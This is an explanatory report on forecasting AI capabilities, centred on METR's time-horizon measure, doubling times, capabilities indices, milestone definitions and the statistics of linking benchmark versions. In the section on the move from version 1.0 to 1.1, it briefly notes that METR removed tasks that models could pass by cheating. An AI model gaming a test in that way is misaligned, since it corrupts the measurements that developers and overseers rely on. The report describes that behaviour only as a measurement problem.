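# Forecasting AI capability trends from early and sparse evidence

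## What it means to forecast before there is a trend

AI capability forecasting means estimating when AI systems will be able to do a given thing, or how well they will do it by a given date. Most of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to successive models so that they can plot results from different years on one chart. When many points lie close to a line, the forecaster extends the line. Forecasting is harder earlier, when the chart has only one or three points, or when every score is zero. Developers and governments need dates at that stage too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) points out that many leading developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities, and safeguards take time to build.

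One question illustrates most of the difficulties: when will a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, reach a 50% time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours? A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it is expected to complete at a stated success rate, here 50%. Kwa and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They simply extended that trend to estimate that a frontier model would reach the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

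Suppose the best model one January has a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The horizon is an *indicator*, a quantity that people measure repeatedly to follow or predict capability. The *milestone*, the defined level whose date the forecaster wants to predict, is 167 hours, about four doublings away. If the *doubling time* (how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double) is four months, the milestone arrives in May of the next year, or a year later if the doubling time is seven months. A *precursor* is an indicator that should move before the capability appears. Here it might be the share of a month-long project's separate stages that a model can finish while it still fails at the whole project.

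Suppose a model crosses the one-month horizon of 167 hours in May. Testing takes some weeks, the first estimate is anywhere from 60 to 500 hours, and it becomes clear that the frontier has passed 167 hours only when a stronger model arrives in September. Those four months are the *confirmation lag*, the time between an event and its reliable recognition. If the horizon doubles every four months, the frontier has reached two months by the time anyone is sure it has passed one.

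### No ability, a few points, a trend

Until some model shows the ability, every model scores zero or at the level of random guessing, and such scores give very little information. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2, would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was much better. A forecaster with only that benchmark would have recorded no progress between the two. At this stage, a forecaster knows that the ability is absent (if the test is fair), how its precursors have been developing, and perhaps how long comparable abilities took to arrive, but can't tell from the zeros whether the wait will be one year or ten.

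A few early measurements roughly establish the level of a capability and usually its direction, but they leave its rate of change uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example. On January 14, 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run pace implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra could not tell whether the recent pace was faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with 15 and 40 as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval on the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was consistent both with almost no change since January and with a model that had already passed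 her year-end forecast.

An *established trend* is a rate of change backed by enough comparable measurements to exclude the main rival rates. Kwa and colleagues' estimate for 2019 to 2025 comes close, with a doubling time of 207 days and a 95% interval of 166 to 240. When the rate is known this well, even large errors in the level have a limited effect on the forecast. If every measured horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, the forecast date would move by just under two years. More measurements of the past still cannot show whether the rate will continue.

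The one-month question fits all three descriptions. The long-run rate was fairly well established by 2025. The estimate of the pace since 2024, which looks faster, rests on far fewer models. And for a long time nobody measured success on month-long tasks, because the hardest tasks in METR's suite took people about 30 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. This is also why dependable forecasts tend to come late. By the time new measurements have narrowed the estimate of the rate, AI is closer to the milestone, so the forecast gives less warning.

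### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A long one, which takes about eight hours, is to write custom GPU code that makes a trading simulation run 30 times faster.

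Skilled professionals are then timed as they attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times), which keeps one very slow person from dominating. If a task has no usable human time, an expert estimates its length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that this was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR adopted in January 2026.

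Next, each model attempts every task several times, using software that gives it access to tools. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, while METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to each model's results:

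p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, with nearly the same doubling time.

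Suppose a model has a 50% horizon (h) of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, one-fifth as long. Because the curve is symmetric on a log scale, the model's chance of success would be 20% at five times h, or 50 hours. At 167 hours, about a month of work, it would be about 8%. The curve therefore implies that a model with a 10-hour horizon can already complete roughly one month-long task in twelve, but a suite that stops at 30 hours cannot test whether the curve holds that far out.

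There is evidence against taking the curve too literally, even for short tasks. The formula assumes that difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption, refitted METR's data, and found difficulty nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. They do not dispute the exponential growth, which comes from the data and is not built into the method, since the fit does not use release dates.

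A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended, as people often assume. Models that succeed are typically several times faster than the human. Success rates can also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

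The figure also depends on whose time one measures and on which tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own code as the people who maintained it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 agents succeeded on 46% of the company's research tasks that take humans two to four hours, and on 35% of those that take four to eight. Read as a success curve, these rates put the 50% point somewhere around two or three hours. Months earlier, METR had measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The models and the scoring differ, but much of the gap presumably comes from the tasks. So "one month" in the running question means one month on METR's kind of task, for a capable person new to the project.

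The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. If the suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon rises together and the slope hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026), carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That factor would move the date when the horizon reaches one month by about five months if the doubling time is four months, and by a little over eight if it is seven. The doubling time itself could still be off if METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

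### What a capabilities index is

A *capabilities index* is a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that the model's score on the benchmark is σ(α × (C − D)), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted all these values together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own, the AECI. The method treats capability as one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true, since Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.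 The index's units also have no meaning by themselves. Nguyen and Fithian see this as a tradeoff, since an index covers many more tests than a time horizon but isn't measured in hours. The two measures do move together, and in Ho and colleagues' data the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

### Why the points are few

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's chart, which covers results up to May 2026, includes 26 models. That is a small number for such an important trend, and more computing power would not have added many models.

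Developers release frontier models when they are ready, so a few months may bring two or none. METR does not test them all. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and in mid-2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time-horizon estimate. Developers also have unreleased models, which outsiders see late or never. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an assessment for which METR's staff could use Anthropic's AECI scores for internal models. The public version omits most of the evidence they thought informative.

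The points are also less independent than they look. Successive models from one developer usually share training methods and data, and Ho and colleagues' results suggest that they also share strengths and weaknesses. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, even across developers. Results from five successive Claude models reflect both AI progress in general and Anthropic's own work, and with so few points it is hard to separate the two.

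Tests also stop being useful over time, and replacing one can leave fewer models with results to compare. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. Data are scarcest for long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and he doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it.

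In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The one-month milestone is ten times that. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates.

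## Choosing the milestone and the indicators

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal from the previous autumn of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, by the company's own estimate, its agents still failed at most research tasks that take a human four to eight hours. Both statements can be true, since "can carry out" might mean nearly always, half the time or once. The definition also doesn't specify which tasks count, how much people may help or what an attempt may cost, and OpenAI judged its own success. Anyone forecasting the intern's arrival in 2025 would have had to guess what would count as meeting the goal.

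Unclear definitions can shift a forecast more than any new measurement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Part of that 69-year difference is real, because companies have to adopt a technology before it replaces anyone. But even when the definition stays the same, framing the question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

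### A milestone that someone can judge

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their longer timelines once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. This milestone is nearly the same as the one in the one-month question, and just as vague. To make it precise, a forecaster has to specify the tasks, the success rate, the permitted resources, the evaluator and the deadline.

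Any test uses a sample from a *task population*, the whole set of tasks to which the result should apply. For the one-month question, the natural population is tasks like METR's, but the definition should also require that they take about a month, or 167 hours of work. In January 2026, METR more than doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more, but none came near 167 hours.

The required success rate changes the forecast date considerably. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it takes 2 to 2.6 more doublings to reach one month. That is a delay of 8 to 10 months if the doubling time is four months, and 14 to 18 months if it is seven.

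Whether AI outperforms humans can also depend on how much time and money each gets. In METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, which covers models from 2024, AI agents outscored human experts on machine-learning research tasks when both had two hours, but the humans gained more from extra time. METR later proposed an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement, and tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each of six models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, above which people were cheaper.

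A fair spending limit for a month-long task is what it would cost to have a human do it. That is about $8,350 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, or $25,000 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the contest.

METR is the obvious evaluator, since the time horizon is its measure. But METR does not test every model, so the definition needs a substitute evaluator, as well as a rule about uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.6, the lower end of METR's interval was less than half the central estimate. With an interval that wide, the central estimate would have to be about 380 hours for the lower end to reach 167. Getting there would take five months longer than reaching a central estimate of 167 hours at the faster pace, and eight months longer at the slower pace.

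In one workable version, a publicly released model reaches the milestone if METR, or another evaluator using METR's tasks and method, gives it a central estimate of at least 167 hours for the 50% horizon. The suite must include at least ten tasks longer than 100 hours, and each attempt must run without human help and cost at most $25,000. The model's release date counts as the date of arrival, provided that the evaluator publishes within six months. A forecaster can then give the probability that a qualifying release happens by, say, the end of 2028. The ten tasks, the $25,000 and the six months are judgment calls, and other choices would be reasonable if made before the results come in. Restricting the question to public models lets outsiders check the result, but it ignores internal models that may reach the milestone months earlier.

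### What to watch

Ideally an indicator would move early, contain little noise and have a close link to the milestone. The available ones all fall short somewhere.

Compute (the computing power used to train and run models) and investment give the longest warning, often years, because companies order chips and build data centers well before they train the models. Sarma and colleagues think both have predictive value, compute because its growth follows from hardware economics and investment because investors have money at stake. Industry totals also change fairly smoothly from year to year. However, both indicators are only weakly linked to the milestone, because converting a quantity of chips into hours of time horizon requires a separate estimate of how the two relate.

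Benchmark scores are much closer to the milestone. The current time horizon is the same quantity as the milestone at an earlier value, and its lead time is the time the remaining doublings take. Forecasters can use other benchmarks while METR's result is pending. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. But benchmark results are noisiest at the frontier, where forecasters most need them. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon covered 3.6 doublings.

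Over many attempts, models succeed occasionally before they succeed reliably, and the success curve gives a rough estimate of the time between the two. Suppose again that a model's 80% horizon is one-fifth of its 50% horizon. If it succeeds on 10% of month-long tasks, its 50% horizon is about 13 hours. Reaching a 50% horizon of one month then takes 3.7 more doublings, or 15 months at the faster pace and 26 at the slower.

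Rare successes are easy to miss. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10% and 20 attempts, that is 88%, so about one time in eight the evaluator would see no successes. But attempts at the same task aren't really independent. A 10% average might mean that the model sometimes succeeds on every task, or that it always completes one unusually easy task in ten and never any of the others. The first case is much stronger evidence of future improvement, because better reliability alone could raise the whole average.

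Staff at AI companies work with models before the public does, so tracking internal use gives insiders a lead of some months. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. Internal use has the large advantage of involving real work, but the numbers are hard to interpret. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, up 62% in a month, though this does not mean the agents had become 62% more capable.

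Success rates on researchers' requests are more informative. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and excludes uncertain ones. In its September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Expert judgment is available at any time, even when there is nothing to measure, and can look decades ahead, but it is very noisy. The median survey forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. People who work closely with the data can be wrong too. Cotra's January forecast proved wrong within weeks. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, before METR estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about twice as fast. The relevance of expert forecasts also depends on how closely the question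 the experts answered matches the milestone.

Experts may be more useful for working out what an ability depends on than for predicting when it will arrive. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes a method that uses them this way. Experts list the abilities that AI would need on the way to some distant capability, then draw a causal graph of them. An arrow from memory to planning, for instance, means that progress on memory makes planning possible or easier. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a canary, or early warning, because progress on it could bring several others within reach. The paper illustrates the method with a map of the route to high-level machine intelligence, in which one candidate canary is flexible memory, the ability to store and reuse knowledge.

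A map for month-long software projects might have arrows from accurate record-keeping to resuming work after an interruption, revising a plan and dividing a job among several agents. An evaluator could test record-keeping on two-day tasks, long before any model finished a month-long one. But canaries depend on expert beliefs about how an ability has to develop, unlike the precursors that researchers find by studying models in training. Those beliefs could be wrong, since a model that could hold the whole project in its working memory might hardly need records. The map also gives no dates, so a forecaster can use it to decide what to measure but needs other evidence to estimate timing.

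### Why compute cannot yet predict the horizon

In principle, one could forecast from compute by plotting time horizons against training compute, extending the growth of compute, and finding the date when it would be enough for a 167-hour horizon. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, wanted to relate compute to capability in this way but concluded that the public record was too thin. Of the 62 selected AI systems in his data, which run to August 12, 2026, only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50% horizon.

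Which data are missing depends on whether a system is open-weight or closed. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon, but 19 have no compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample.

Costa fits a line through seven points, but the line doesn't identify the effect of compute. Algorithms, training data and the effort that models spend on each answer also changed, and seven systems from a short period are not enough to separate their effects. The seven also include none of the 2026 models closest to the milestone. Whether a company discloses its compute depends on the company and the year, so the missing models probably differ from the seven in ways that affect whether they follow the same line.

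Evaluators could fill some of the gaps in compute data by running METR's tasks on open-weight models, whose compute is already known. Costa's recommendations include repeatedly testing a fixed panel of such models. Kwa and colleagues instead plotted horizons against release dates. This method needs no compute data, but it cannot be used to work out what would happen if the growth of compute slowed.

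Costa found that the measurements come from very few sources. Of the 71 substantive quantitative events in his record (benchmark results, field experiments and similar measurements), 52, or 73.2%, came from METR's time-horizon program. Measuring 26 models at two success rates, 50% and 80%, would produce 52 results, so they are even less independent than they look. Costa also summed the squares of the sources' shares, which gave 0.542. The reciprocal is 1.85, so the record is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally large sources.

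His sample is not exhaustive, and he doesn't blame METR, whose documentation made the audit possible. Still, a flaw in METR's tasks or human completion times would affect most of this evidence, and no other long-running program of the same kind exists to reveal it. Changes between test versions add to the uncertainty.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

METR's horizon is the right indicator if the milestone is a horizon on METR's tasks, but many people want to know something else. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that those who share the chart often mean to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Lee notes that in a workplace, goals change halfway through, one job depends on another, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

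Kinniment and colleagues included some work of this kind in METR's November 2026 update. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks with checkable answers, exponential growth continued. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives a reward for success, works best when a program can check the result. The evaluation-design result shows a large gap between the two kinds of work, but it cannot show whether the gap is closing, because near misses and hopeless attempts both count as zero.

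Naam tried to measure the gap with data from inside companies. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. From benchmarks, he would expect horizons of roughly six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times longer. He derives these horizons from capabilities-index scores with the rule of thumb above, so any error in the rule also affects the ratios. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, is at least consistent with a large gap, since the company finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some components.

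Someone who believes METR's trend can accept all of this. If workplace horizons are always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, they reach one month about five doublings later, which is 20 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower. A constant gap changes the date but not the doubling time, and the same would be true of a tenfold error in all of Kwa and colleagues' measurements. Naam replies that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predict. If benchmark horizons doubled every four months and workplace horizons every eight, the gap would double every eight months.

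OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. OpenAI estimated October success rates of 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. If every task takes the geometric midpoint of its band (2.8 or 5.7 hours), an S-curve through each month's two points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, within the range of METR's estimates. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

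So Naam may well be right about reliable work, but the constant-gap reply does fairly well at the 50% level, which the one-month question uses. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie far outside the two-to-eight-hour range of the data. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own kind of work doubled every five months, it would go from 2.2 hours to one month in a little over two and a half years.

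Two bands in two months are little evidence, and the mix of tasks was changing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. This could matter a lot, because success varies so much by type of work. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. If a team's requests went from half monitoring and half serving code to four-fifths monitoring, its success rate would rise from 52% to 68% with no change in the model. A changing mix can also understate improvement, and OpenAI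 said in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time.

The gap may also not stay constant for a more general reason. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises unevenly with task length even within METR's suite. If it rises differently on office work, the same improvement in a model will add more doublings on one scale than on the other.

### Abilities outside the indicators

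Naam thinks benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, worries about the opposite mistake. A forecaster who tracks today's tasks tends to imagine a future AI that does the same things better, and so underestimates how many new things it will do. Erdil's example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics.

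Erdil makes the same objection to the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the roughly 20% of tasks exposed to language models and assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable. Erdil accepts the estimate as reasonable for better language models, but objects that it leaves out everything AI could not yet do. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, adds that many prominent claims about tasks beyond AI's reach quickly turned out to be false.

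This objection is weaker for the one-month question than for broader ones. Erdil himself thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, and AI passed that level on METR's software tasks years ago. The objection is stronger for work such as designing useful evaluations, where a trend line through zeros would put success absurdly far off. But forecasters can't tell from past surprises which ability will come next, or when. They can keep tasks in the test set even when every model fails them, and run each new model on those tasks, because the first success will be the earliest measurement anyone gets.

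## Checking that the measure has not changed

On March 3, 2026, METR lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to just under 12 after correcting a mistake in its calculation. The model and its results on the tasks had not changed. Anyone who recorded the two figures as successive measurements would see the frontier move back by about a quarter of a doubling, which is one month of progress at the faster pace and nearly two at the slower.

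Tests change often enough that a forecaster should check whether an indicator has changed before fitting a trend to it. The check has five steps: record which version of the test produced each number, separate revisions from new observations, link the versions through models scored on both, test the slope of the link, and look for a ceiling. *Linking* means placing scores from two versions of a test, or from two different tests, on one scale.

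### What to record

Costa lists several things that can change the score of an unchanged model: the benchmark and its version, the prompts and agent software, the computing budget for each attempt, the judge or scoring procedure, and the date. He therefore logs releases, results, corrections and changes of method as separate dated events.

For time horizons, each row needs at least the model's release date, the date of the estimate, the version of the task suite, the agent software, and a note on whether the number predates the March correction. One model can have several rows. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has an estimate of 289 minutes from METR's first suite and 320 minutes from the second, and any given fit should include only one of them. The superseded rows are worth keeping because they show what a forecaster could have known at the time.

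### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

When METR moved from version 1.0 of its suite to version 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53 others, giving 26 of the edited tasks a new human completion time. Most of the removals and edits dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that a model could easily pass by cheating. METR also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

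To see how much the software mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, o3's horizon barely changed, at 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. METR concluded that most of the overall change came from the new tasks and from random variation between runs.

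Seven models in METR's January table have a 50% horizon from both versions:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

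Horizons fell for the two oldest models and rose for the five newer ones, so no single multiplier converts old horizons into new ones. Mixing the versions can badly distort estimates of short-term growth. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose by 109% on the old suite and by 50% on the new one. A chart that compared GPT-5's old value with Opus 4.5's new value would show a rise of 132%.

A link between the versions can take the form

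log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If b is 1, the revision only shifted the scale, multiplying every horizon by the same factor and leaving doubling times unchanged. If b is above 1, the revision also stretched the scale. Costa estimates b at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, a doubling on the old scale is a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, and a trend that doubled every seven months on the old scale doubles every 5.8 months on the new one. METR's own doubling time for models since 2023 shortened by a similar proportion, from 165 to 131 days.

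A fit to the January table gives a slope of about 1.26, steeper than Costa's. This is probably because Costa took his values in August, after the March correction had lowered the horizons of strong models and raised those of weak ones. A fit linking two versions should therefore also be reported with the date of its values.

The slope also depends heavily on GPT-4. Costa got slopes between 1.126 and 1.275 when he dropped each model in turn, but the two lowest points are both versions of GPT-4, so when he dropped one, the other still anchored the low end of the line. Without either of them, the January values give a slope of 1.03, though with only five points the true slope could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5. For models released in 2025, then, the revision may have been little more than an increase of about 23%. The evidence for a stretch comes almost entirely from comparing those models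 with two from 2023.

The two readings differ widely at a horizon of one month, which is 167 hours on the old scale. The line through all seven models converts that to about 640 hours on the new scale, while a plain 23% increase converts it to 205. The gap is 1.6 doublings, or 7 months of progress at the faster pace and 11 at the slower. No model in the table has a horizon anywhere near that long, so the data can't show which reading is right.

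Links are just as risky below the range of the common models. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on version 1.1, and kept their old values when it calculated the long-run trend. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the earliest points are identical in both series. Lee gives GPT-3.5's horizon as about 30 seconds. The seven-model line would convert that to 9 seconds, but the shortest horizon used to fit the line is more than ten times longer.

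### How many common models a link needs

Costa calculates how large a stretch would have to be for a test on METR's seven common models to detect it reliably. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. At the usual 5% significance level, the slope would have to differ from 1 by about 0.25 for the test to have 80% power. For a difference as large as the one Costa observed, the power was about 63%, so METR's revision was only moderately likely to yield a significant result even if the stretch was real.

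The standard error of the slope is roughly

s / (d × √n)

where s is the scatter of the points around the line, d is the spread of the old scores on the log scale, and n is the number of common models. To detect a slope of 1.10 instead of 1.25, the error has to be 2.5 times smaller, which by this formula takes 2.5² times as many models, or about 44. Costa's answer is lower, at 31. With only seven points the test has to estimate the scatter from very little data and sets a stricter threshold to compensate, and this penalty shrinks as models are added. His other example links two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, through six models, and there the same calculation gives 23.

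To detect a 10% stretch, METR would have had to retest nearly all of the 33 models it had measured on version 1.0. Fewer models are needed if their capabilities are more widely spread. Doubling the spread reduces the error as much as quadrupling the number of models, so a few weak, middling and strong models are more useful than a dozen close to the frontier. Costa's figures of 23 and 31 assume the same spread as in the existing data.

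An undetected 10% stretch is tolerable for the one-month question. It would shorten the time for four doublings from 28 months to about 25.5 at the slower pace, and from 16 months to about 14.5 at the faster pace. A forecaster with only seven models measured on both versions could reasonably report the trend on each version separately and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

The MMLU comparison also shows that the slope depends on the scale used for the scores. It is 1.312 with raw percentages, 1.984 with their logarithms, and 0.976 with the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which enlarges differences near 0% and 100%. The same six pairs of scores can therefore look like a plain shift or a twofold stretch. The logit is a natural choice for scores with a floor and a ceiling, but Costa points out that this alone doesn't make it correct. On the logit scale, the test had only 6% power at the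 observed difference, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate, so its failure to find a stretch is almost no evidence that there wasn't one.

### Linking many tests at once

A capabilities index links dozens of tests. Suppose that the slope α in Ho and colleagues' formula, σ(α × (C − D)), is 1 for two tests, and that one model scores 73% on the older test and 27% on the newer. Its capability is then one unit above the difficulty of the older test and one unit below that of the newer, so the newer test is two units harder. A model that scores 50% on the newer test is therefore two units more capable than a model that scores 50% on the older, even if the two models have no test in common.

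One shared model was enough there only because the slopes were known. When they are not, the formula implies

logit(score 2) = (α₂/α₁) × logit(score 1) + α₂ × (D₁ − D₂)

This link is the same kind as Costa's, with α₂/α₁ as the slope, and it has the same shortage of models scored on both tests. Ho and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Indirect links also help, since two tests can be connected through a third.

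The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted benchmark scores unchanged, and so does doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Because they estimate all the values together, new data can still change the capability scores of old models. A forecaster should therefore take the whole series from one edition of an index rather than append the newest score to a saved copy.

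The method assumes that each benchmark is the same test for every model. That is doubtful for some of the data, since outside evaluators often ran different models with different software. A revised benchmark should be treated as a new benchmark, with its own difficulty and slope. Some models must also score well away from 0% and 100%. On the newest and hardest tests, most models score near zero, where the curve is almost flat, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated those tests' difficulty.

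Converting an index into hours requires another link. Ho and colleagues' version is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

By this formula, a one-month horizon corresponds to a capability of about 3.74. GPT-5, the most capable model in their data, scores 2.65, so applying the formula to a one-month horizon assumes that it holds far beyond the models used to fit it. They also tried predicting horizons from single benchmarks. FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, accounted for 97% of the variation in horizons, more than the index did, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a horizon, and they suspect that the figure overstates how well the test predicts horizons. They couldn't try this for 20 of the 38 benchmarks, which each had fewer than five models in common with METR's data.

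### The ceiling

A test is *saturated* when it is so nearly solved that it no longer separates strong models. This is easy to see on an ordinary benchmark, because scores bunch up just below 100%. A time horizon has no maximum, so it can keep rising after the suite has run out of hard tasks, and the estimates become erratic instead of flat. METR (2026) already called version 1.1 nearly saturated in a progress report for February 2026.

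The time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, but the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate and more than twice as long as any task in the suite. Lee explains that METR brackets a model's ability between tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available.
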